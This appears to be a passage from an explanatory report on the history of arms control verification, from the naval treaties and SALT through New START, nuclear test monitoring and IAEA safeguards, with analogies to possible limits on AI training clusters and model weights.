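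New verified agreements have become rare. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examine 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and count 17 with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They attribute the decline to the loss of a rare combination of mutual trust and mutual vulnerability. The exact numbers are uncertain because the paper lists the SALT agreements of the 1970s as examples of independent inspection, although SALT had no inspectors. Verification has continued despite the lack of new agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report about 3,000 verification activities a year by the International Atomic Energy Agency alone.

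Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements have no oversight provisions, but this does not always mean that compliance goes unchecked. The naval treaties had none, and the parties used their own intelligence to check compliance. For autonomous weapons, Wan, Tefera and colleagues suggest using the ban on cluster munitions as a model. A coalition of willing states negotiated that ban to a deadline and without a veto. It gained 111 members, but not the United States, Russia or China. A similar AI treaty might establish a norm, but it would leave the leading developers unchecked.

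### The missing treaties

All these comparisons rest on a few dozen verified agreements, many of them between the same two governments. Negotiators also copied earlier texts, so START and New START are not independent successes. Selection bias is a deeper problem. States usually sign agreements they expect to be able to verify, so a good record among signed treaties partly reflects the choice of easy cases. There are almost no treaties in the dead zone, so hardly anyone has tried inspections there.

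Including failed proposals helps correct for this. Vaynman and Volpe include failed talks, and the data set for Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* covers agreements that states proposed after 1945 as well as those they signed. Neither source can cover ideas that officials abandoned before proposing them.

Whether a technology is controlled also depends on whether states want to limit it. Vaynman and Volpe left components and production tools, including semiconductors and powerful computers, out of their 24 technologies. States had seen little to gain from limiting these, so including them would have filled the dead zone with cases that only seemed to support the theory. Proposals to limit AI chips now give states a reason to consider such limits, so the lack of past treaties on computing is weak evidence about what states could verify.

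### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe did not score AI but expect it to fall in the dead zone, because any sign of a system's purpose would lie deep in its code, and governments would refuse to show code that might reveal how other weapons and products work. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that both Washington and Beijing are wrong to treat AI as a weapon to count and cap, because it is a general-purpose capability and the real contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against a treaty on AI as a whole, but a weaker one against limits on a single input such as chips, which inspectors can count.

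A *training cluster* is a large group of linked chips used to train AI models. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe score both semiconductors and high-performance computers low on distinguishability and high on integration, which would put clusters in the dead zone. But those scores concern whether a use is military or civilian. An agreement could instead limit every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, though this would also restrict civilian work. Inspectors would then have to tell large runs from permitted computing, which is a narrower task and the reason Baker is more hopeful.

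Integration is also open to dispute. Computing is everywhere, but the largest clusters are expensive and few, like nuclear plants. Inspecting a cluster that only trains models may expose mainly AI secrets, but if the cluster also serves military and commercial customers, inspection exposes their secrets too. The nuclear comparison therefore works best for dedicated clusters under a rule based on size, though even their secrets may be worth more than a power station's.

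Model weights fit the dead zone much more clearly. The same file can serve a hospital or an army, users can switch between these purposes almost instantly, and an extra copy costs next to nothing. Inspection could expose nearby secrets, and an inspector who obtains the file also obtains the capability itself. The inspected state could therefore tolerate very little direct access.

AI-enabled weapons are harder to classify. A warship with an AI targeting system is still easy to recognise, but an outside observer can't see whether a person or the software chooses its targets, and a software update can change which of them does. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, warns that military and civilian AI systems are also becoming harder to separate. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*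 (2025) focuses on a narrower category, lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, and argues that rules must be based on how the models behave. Such rules would make it clearer what negotiators are regulating, but checking compliance could require tests that expose the weapon's weaknesses.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. States would watch for harmful acts without having to inspect the systems behind them. They could respond only after the damage was done, but Vaynman and Volpe think this risk may be tolerable because the approach avoids much of the exposure that inspections bring. It suits a ban on attacking particular targets better than a requirement for human control, since a strike looks much the same whether a person or a machine selected the target.

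## Treaties that limited weapons and weapon tests

In 1922 five naval powers agreed to cap the size and number of their large warships without giving one another the right to inspect. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 British Admiralty paper that called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Tonnage was harder to check. The parties told one another the displacement of each new ship, but a hull that sits slightly deeper than declared looks much like one that matches its declaration. The Admiralty knew that espionage would miss a small excess and accepted this because it expected to notice a large one.

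Several governments cheated. Cruisers could displace at most 10,000 tons, but Italy's Zara class displaced about 11,500. Britain saw one of these ships, the *Gorizia*, up close in 1936, when an explosion on board forced it into dock at Gibraltar. Germany had accepted a 35,000-ton limit for battleships in separate agreements with Britain, but it built the *Bismarck* at about 41,700 tons, 19 per cent over the limit. The Admiralty largely believed the declared figure, so its confidence in 1932 had been too high. The extra tonnage made individual ships tougher, but no navy built a battleship in secret. The treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade and collapsed after Japan openly withdrew.

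### Counting silos from orbit

When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on nuclear missiles in 1969, the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, so they chose limits that satellites could check. SALT I, the interim agreement of 1972, barred both sides from starting new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. These launchers were usually silos, which are large and do not move. The agreement did not limit missiles in storage or the number of warheads on each missile. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the main fear was a surprise attack, in which stored weapons could not be used.

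The United States and the Soviet Union still had disputes even with satellite pictures. In 1973 the United States noticed Soviet construction that resembled new missile silos. Soviet officials said in the standing commission that the structures were launch-control centres, and later evidence confirmed this. The Soviet side also complained about shelters that American crews had put over silos during construction, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. The two sides could resolve these disputes because each could watch the disputed structures for years.

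Satellites could not see inside a missile to count its warheads, so SALT II, signed in 1979, used a counting rule. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every launcher for that type counted towards a separate limit on launchers of multiple-warhead missiles. This avoided the need for inspectors, but it treated some missiles as more heavily armed than they were. The United States never ratified SALT II, though it and the Soviet Union each said they would observe the treaty as long as the other did.

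| Agreement (year signed) | Main limit for each side | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | No new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | National technical means |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Two missile-defence sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors each | National technical means |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250 | National technical means |
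| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, inspections, monitoring at a factory gate |
| START (1991) | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Satellites, data exchange, inspections, monitoring at factory gates |
| SORT (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | START's measures, until START expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads | Satellites, data exchange, up to 18 inspections a year |

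### Inspectors at the factory gate

The missiles the INF Treaty banned were small, and their mobile launchers could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors would see in American plants, including stealth technology, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA recommended doing without inspections.

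The two sides settled for much less in the treaty. Inspectors visited the listed missile bases and watched the destruction of the missiles, and each side stationed a permanent team outside one of the other's factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors therefore had to tell the two apart as missiles left the plant in their canisters. An X-ray scanner at the gate imaged part of each canister, which was enough to recognise an SS-20 but revealed little about the SS-25. The United States signed the treaty understanding that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

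By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Before the signing, however, the Soviet Union had given SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without telling the Americans. Washington learned of them in 1990, when East Germany disclosed its own. The inspectors had missed these missiles through no fault of their own, because nobody had declared the sites that held them.

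START tracked each weapon from when it entered the count until its owner destroyed or converted it. The parties exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers, and inspectors checked samples of the data under a 74-page protocol. New START simplified the inspections but gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique number. Each side updated the whole database every six months and reported most changes within days. An inspector who read the number on a missile could check whether the database listed it at that base. A country hiding a missile would have had to keep it away from every declared base, or give it a copied number and risk an inspector finding the same number elsewhere.

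The two treaties also counted warheads differently. START assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked that individual missiles carried no more. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. This count was more accurate, but two missiles of the same type could carry different loads, so one inspection revealed less about the rest of the force.

### One inspection under New START

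To inspect a Russian missile base, the United States gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the base. Up to ten inspectors flew to an agreed airport in Russia, where the team leader announced the destination. The ban on moving missiles off the base took effect within the hour, and Russian escorts took the team there.

At the base, Russian officers listed the deployed missiles and the number of warheads on each. The leader of the inspection team picked one missile. Its crew opened the front section, with the warheads under covers. The inspectors counted the warheads and compared the total with the number the officers had listed. If the Russians said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could ask for the neutron test. Both sides then signed a report that recorded any disagreements, which went to the treaty's commission.

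Each country could make ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. By the US State Department's count, the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Nine years at the maximum rate would give 324 inspections, so both sides used nearly their whole allowance until the pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. The State Department certified Russian compliance every year in this period. That is good evidence against widespread overloading at declared bases, though it can't rule out a few extra warheads on missiles that inspectors didn't choose to check.

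The United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and had removed them from the count. Russian officials complained that they could not confirm that the changes were permanent. Inspections never settled the complaint, and the commission was still discussing it when the treaty broke down.

### A radar and a missile

Two violations, one Soviet and one Russian, show why a failure to detect cheating must be distinguished from a failure to respond to it. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help run a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, years before it would be ready. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989, after the United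 States had made the radar's removal a condition for a new strategic arms treaty, and then dismantled it. In *No Losers*, Perkovich counts this as cheating that the Soviet Union later corrected.

The second violation ended the INF Treaty. Its inspections had stopped in 2001 because the parties had limited them to thirteen years. According to the US government, Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The treaty let a state test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 km. Each test looked permissible by itself, so American intelligence had to establish that both used the same missile.

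The United States raised the suspected violation with Russia in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014 and named the missile in 2017, by which time Russia had deployed it. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 km and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The treaty's commission met twice about the dispute without resolving it. NATO endorsed the American finding in December 2018, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Six years later, Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia was firing the missile at Ukraine, and Reuters reported that one had flown more than 1,200 km.

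About five years passed between the first test of the 9M729 missile and the first complaint, and another six between the complaint and the end of the treaty. Detection was slow, but it came before deployment. Washington had no way to make Moscow stop. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had wanted a new treaty more than it wanted the radar, but Russia had no comparable reason to give up the missile. Perkovich suggests that Moscow may have come to see the INF Treaty as a bad bargain because the military balance had shifted since 1987. More inspections might not have helped much, because the permanent American team had been stationed outside the ballistic-missile plant at Votkinsk and a different company made the 9M729.

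Verification also does not protect against legal withdrawal. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Russia was complying with it.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the point about timing to AI. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has trained the model and copied it, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. The Krasnoyarsk radar stayed in one place, half built, throughout the dispute over it, but a finished set of model weights would leave no such interval for argument.

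### How New START ended

Inspections never resumed after the pandemic. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would not admit American inspectors for the time being. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections and a meeting of the commission. Russia suspended its participation the next month but promised to respect the numerical limits, and the United States then withheld its own data. For the treaty's last three years, both governments relied largely on their own intelligence, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) notes. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but it could no longer say with confidence how many warheads Russia had deployed.

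New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

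Nothing had replaced New START by December 2026. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Under older arrangements, the United States and Russia still warn each other of certain missile launches and run 24-hour centres for urgent messages, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports. The paper also discusses a voluntary promise by all three countries to stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could probably support a rough check on compliance, but they could not show how many warheads the missiles carried.

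### Three inspections or seven

Bans on nuclear tests raise a different problem, because a nuclear explosion lasts a fraction of a second. Explosions in the air, in space or under water produce radioactive debris or other signals that distant sensors can detect. An underground explosion produces mainly seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too. Seismologists tell the two apart partly by direction, since an explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. An explosion also produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose waves through the deep earth are equally strong. A source 50 km down must be natural, because nobody can place a bomb that deep. These methods work well on strong signals. In the early 1960s many weaker signals remained ambiguous, and the only way to settle them was to send inspectors to look for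 a crater, a drill hole or radioactive gas.

By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three such inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union has 50 ambiguous events in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random. Three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of hitting at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. A 55 per cent chance is clearly better, but no calculation can settle whether 28 per cent is enough to deter or 55 per cent enough to rely on. That depends on how much a few secret tests would be worth to Moscow, how much Washington could bear to lose, and what the Soviet Union would lose to spies on each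 visit.

The talks failed to produce a complete ban. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued them for decades. The parties checked compliance with the ban on other tests through national technical means, which are each country's own monitoring systems.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher built her history of nuclear verification around disputes of this kind. In Daley's summary, she argues that the quality of monitoring does not determine what counts as adequate verification. Evidence about instruments' limits and measurable false-alarm rates narrows the range of reasonable positions. Within that range, governments and their domestic opponents decide how much risk to accept, and some use real uncertainty to block agreements they dislike for other reasons.

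Muffled explosions were the favourite example of American opponents of a test ban. A bomb in the middle of a large underground cavity pushes on air before it pushes on rock, which weakens the seismic signal. American experiments in a Mississippi salt dome in the 1960s found a reduction by a factor of about 70. For hard rock, seismologists often use a formula of the form

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. An ordinary explosion of 5 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 5.0. Magnitude is a logarithm of the signal's strength, so a signal 70 times weaker lowers it by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85, to roughly 3.1. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each step down in magnitude, so analysts would have to search through roughly 70 times as many.

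Muffling worked, but it was difficult to carry out. Fully muffling a one-kiloton explosion in salt takes a cavity about 50 metres across, with a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres, and the volume grows in proportion to the yield. A state violating a ban would have to dig the cavity in secret, dispose of the salt, and keep the radioactive gas from leaking out. Opponents of a ban assumed that a determined state could manage all this, while supporters stressed how many things could go wrong and the consequences of being caught. The salt-dome experiments did not settle the disagreement.

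Gallagher's thesis convincingly explains the American debate, but measurement still made a difference. Better seismology reduced the number of ambiguous events, which removed some objections for good. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe also mattered, since the gap between three and seven inspections came partly from a Soviet fear of espionage. Daley expects the same contest over limits on AI training. Someone will have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. An opponent could then present every imaginable evasion as proof that the limit is unverifiable.

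### Measuring together

Joint measurement settled at least one such argument. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding that limit. The accusation depended on calibration, because rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the seismic signal than rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The same explosion therefore registers about 0.35 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan. An analyst who ignored this difference and used the formula above would estimate a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 440 kilotons.

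In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The visitors lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable was crushed. They could then compare this yield with the seismic records and correct the calibration. Each host had to allow foreign instruments very near a nuclear device, a risk it had long refused to take. Both countries ratified the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990, with new verification rules.

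A slower effort had begun in Geneva in 1976, before any government had agreed to a complete test ban, when a disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its members, from both blocs and from neutral countries, worked out how to combine seismic data from stations around the world and tried the system in three large exercises between 1984 and the mid-1990s. Their designs went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley recommends similar joint testing for AI, but on a schedule much shorter than two decades.

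The International Monitoring System of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will have 321 stations when complete, and most already work. They detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield below one kiloton, and the network was still incomplete, but more than twenty stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon. The stations found no radioactive xenon after the second test, in 2009. The system's overall detection record is impressive, although North Korea announced its tests and made no great effort to muffle them.

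False alarms have occurred, though less often than sceptics feared. In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test near the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, but seismologists traced the signal to an earthquake under the sea, more than 100 km from the test site. If the seismic data had been inconclusive, an inspection could have settled the question. The test-ban treaty provides for inspections, but nobody can demand one because it has not entered into force. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when opponents argued that it could not be verified, and the monitoring system's later record has not changed the outcome. The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss US allegations that China had resumed testing. Neither government could send inspectors to check the allegations.

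## Nuclear safeguards in civilian industry

Seismic stations can detect a nuclear test, but by then the state already has a bomb. Obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium is usually the slowest step in building one, and civilian nuclear plants can produce both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept these checks, known as *safeguards*, on all their nuclear material.

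According to Mayhew and colleagues, a board of American consultants, among the first experts to consider inspections, warned in 1946 that inspection "superimposed on an otherwise uncontrolled exploitation of atomic energy by national governments" would not be adequate. The board wanted an international authority to own the dangerous plants, but governments kept them and accepted inspectors instead.

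### Following the material

Mined uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90. Enrichment plants raise the share, now by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Uranium is classed as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants separate it by dissolving the used fuel in acid.

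Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. Each plant records what comes in and goes out, and the state reports the figures to the IAEA. At intervals the plant's staff measure everything on site and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports and measure some of the material themselves. Their measurements seldom match the books exactly, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks in pipes. This hardly matters at a power reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, but it matters a great deal at a reprocessing plant. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, puts the usual discrepancy there at 0.5 to 1 per cent of what passes through. A small plant that handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium,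 would have an annual discrepancy of 4 to 8 kg, and 8 kg is enough for a bomb. Cochran concludes that a state could divert this much over a year with little risk of discovery.

Accounting has weaknesses, but inspectors have other tools. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras record what moves between visits. Inspectors also compare each building with the design the state has submitted, looking for features such as a pipe that bypasses the measuring points. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists tricks that inspectors should expect from operators, including falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. The IAEA can catch borrowing by inspecting both plants at once or by arriving at short notice on a random date.

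The host is the sending state here, and the rules protect its secrets. On routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed points in a plant. At centrifuge plants, they may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but under a procedure that protects the machines' design. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory measures the enrichment of the particles collected. The IAEA introduced this method in the mid-1990s. In an analysis quoted by Cochran, Marvin Miller says it dramatically improved the agency's ability to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium at declared plants.

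### How much material and how much time

The IAEA plans inspections around the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready, and inspects more often where that time is shorter.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a sudden diversion |
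|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, in unused fuel or other compounds | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Cochran, drawing on the work of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, considers the estimate for metal realistic. Los Alamos needed nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. But if the IAEA's goal is to detect missing material within a month, a state could finish making parts about three weeks before the IAEA noticed. Cochran adds that even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop a state that is ready to build. If he is right, safeguards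 on separated plutonium can deter diversion by making discovery likely, but they can't provide timely detection.

The Council also wants to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about one-eighth of their current values. By its estimates, a state with little technical skill needs 6 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb, which is about as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. A highly skilled state needs 3 kg for the same bomb and 1 kg for a one-kiloton bomb. Cutting the official 8 kg of plutonium to about 1 kg therefore matches the estimate for a highly skilled state building a one-kiloton bomb. For a less capable state building its first bomb, the official 8 kg is only moderately too high.

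### What a random check can find

Inspectors rarely measure every container. Suppose a store holds N containers, material is missing from m of them, and inspectors check n at random. Each short container escapes with a probability of 1 − n/N, so the chance of finding at least one is

detection chance ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

If material is missing from 50 of 1,000 containers, checking 45 gives a 1 − 0.955⁵⁰, or about 90 per cent, chance of detecting the loss. The rule is approximate because inspectors don't check the same container twice. An exact calculation gives 44 containers for the same chance of detection, and Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, find that the IAEA's version never exceeds the exact number by more than three.

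The rule works much less well when few containers are short. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), a study of audits of digital records, uses the same arithmetic to calculate that an audit of one record in ten has a better than 99 per cent chance of selecting at least one of fifty bad records, but only a 10 per cent chance of selecting the bad record if there is only one.

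A state with 1,000 containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium, could divert a significant quantity (8 kg) by emptying eight of them. Inspectors would have to check about 250 containers to have a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one, but a simple detector would be enough to identify it. If the state instead took 8 grams from every container, every container inspectors checked would be short, but only a very precise measurement would reveal the loss. The IAEA therefore combines many quick checks with a few precise ones. If the significant quantity were lowered to 1 kg, as critics propose, a single empty container would matter, and inspectors would have to check 900 to have the same chance of finding it.

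The IAEA decides what chance of missing a diversion it will accept, then works out the sample from that. It accepts a higher chance in more credible states and at less sensitive plants, according to *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the reactor fuel and found it all there. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working towards a bomb at several secret sites and in other buildings at the centre that inspectors had no routine right to enter. The effort had grown after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. It mainly used large electromagnets called calutrons to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons in the Second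 World War and then abandoned them as inefficient, and Western intelligence agencies did not expect anyone to revive them. The American target list at the start of the 1991 Gulf War included two Iraqi nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to seize the safeguarded reactor fuel and make one bomb from it within months, before inspectors could raise the alarm. The war stopped this plan. An Iraqi engineer who defected in 1991 described the calutrons, almost a decade after work on them had begun. Estimates of how long Iraq still needed for a bomb ranged from months to a few years.

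### The Additional Protocol

Safeguards had checked the nuclear activities Iraq declared but missed its undeclared ones. The IAEA could already request a *special inspection* at undeclared locations, but it first had to consult the state and get its agreement, and a request amounted to an accusation. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model *Additional Protocol*, which states can add to their safeguards agreements.

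A state with an additional protocol reports much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can take environmental samples, and can ask for access elsewhere in the country to settle a question about the state's reports. The state may ask for managed access to protect sensitive information, but inspectors must still be able to establish that nothing undeclared is there. If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity anywhere in the country, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use and reduce its routine inspections.

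The protocol is voluntary, although by about 2021 the IAEA counted 136 states with one in force, more than two thirds of those with safeguards agreements. Inspectors are not allowed to check the additional reports systematically. A state that cannot provide access may try to satisfy them by other means or at a neighbouring location, and sampling the air or water of a whole region requires the approval of the IAEA's board. The protocol gives the IAEA no spies or reconnaissance satellites, so, as Baker explains, the agency still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find a suspicious site.

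All the major safeguards failures that Baker found occurred under agreements without a protocol. This suggests that the protocol helps, but selection explains some of the difference, since a government with a secret programme has good reason not to sign one.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept an embargo on its oil until it did. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Inspectors from both bodies could go anywhere without notice and destroy what they found. Ordinary safeguards inspectors have never had these powers.

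At first Iraq hid what it could. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutrons away from a base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September another team found documents on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days. Still, by early 1994 the IAEA had destroyed the main nuclear plants and shipped the last of the highly enriched uranium out of the country.

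Iraq had meanwhile made its compliance hard to prove by secretly destroying most of its remaining banned weapons in the summer of 1991 without keeping adequate records. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan and told inspectors that the weapons no longer existed. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents it had withheld for four years. The documents supported much of his account but also showed how long Iraq had been lying, and UNSCOM began to investigate Iraq's methods of concealment.

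That investigation led inspectors to the security units that guarded Saddam Hussein, because the same units had hidden weapons and documents. To understand the concealment, inspectors needed to know where these units were and how they communicated. Anyone planning a coup or an air strike would want the same information. In June 1996, inspectors demanded entry to several of the units' sites, and in the same month Iraq broke up a CIA-backed coup plot. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work as cover for intercepting Iraqi military communications, and US officials confirmed parts of the story.

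Iraq also had little reason to expect a reward for complying. In March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 an American law made it US policy to support removing the regime. That December, after UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing it, the inspectors left and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the units that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq kept inspectors out for the next four years.

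Coe and Vaynman's model fits this situation well. Inspection gave Iraq's main enemy a military advantage, and the surplus that should have made inspection worthwhile for Iraq had almost disappeared. Iraq therefore had reasons to obstruct inspectors even after it had nothing left to hide, although the espionage doesn't excuse its earlier lies, which began before UNSCOM had any listening equipment.

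In November 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq readmitted inspectors. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. It reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American intelligence had judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and Washington had treated Iraq's record of concealment as better evidence than the inspection results. In 2004 the coalition's own search teams confirmed the IAEA's finding, concluding that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and held no stockpiles of banned weapons.

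### North Korea, Libya and Syria

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples and dated them. Separation removes the americium already in the plutonium. More then builds up as one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays with a half-life of about 14 years, so the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 shows when the separation took place. A ratio of one to twenty, for example, means the plutonium was separated about a year earlier. The samples indicated several separations over about three years, and probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared.

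The IAEA had thus caught a false declaration within months of its first inspection. American satellite images then suggested that North Korea was hiding two waste sites, and in February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium plants, and inspectors monitored the freeze, but North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology from Pakistan. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused it of doing so. North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a large centrifuge hall in the complex where inspectors had once monitored the freeze.

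In the second half of the 1990s, Libya began buying centrifuges and a bomb design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Safeguards inspectors knew nothing about the purchases, but British and American intelligence agencies had penetrated the network. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya, already in secret talks with both countries, renounced the programme in December and let inspectors verify its removal. The country was still years from a bomb. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea publicly cited his fate as a reason not to disarm.

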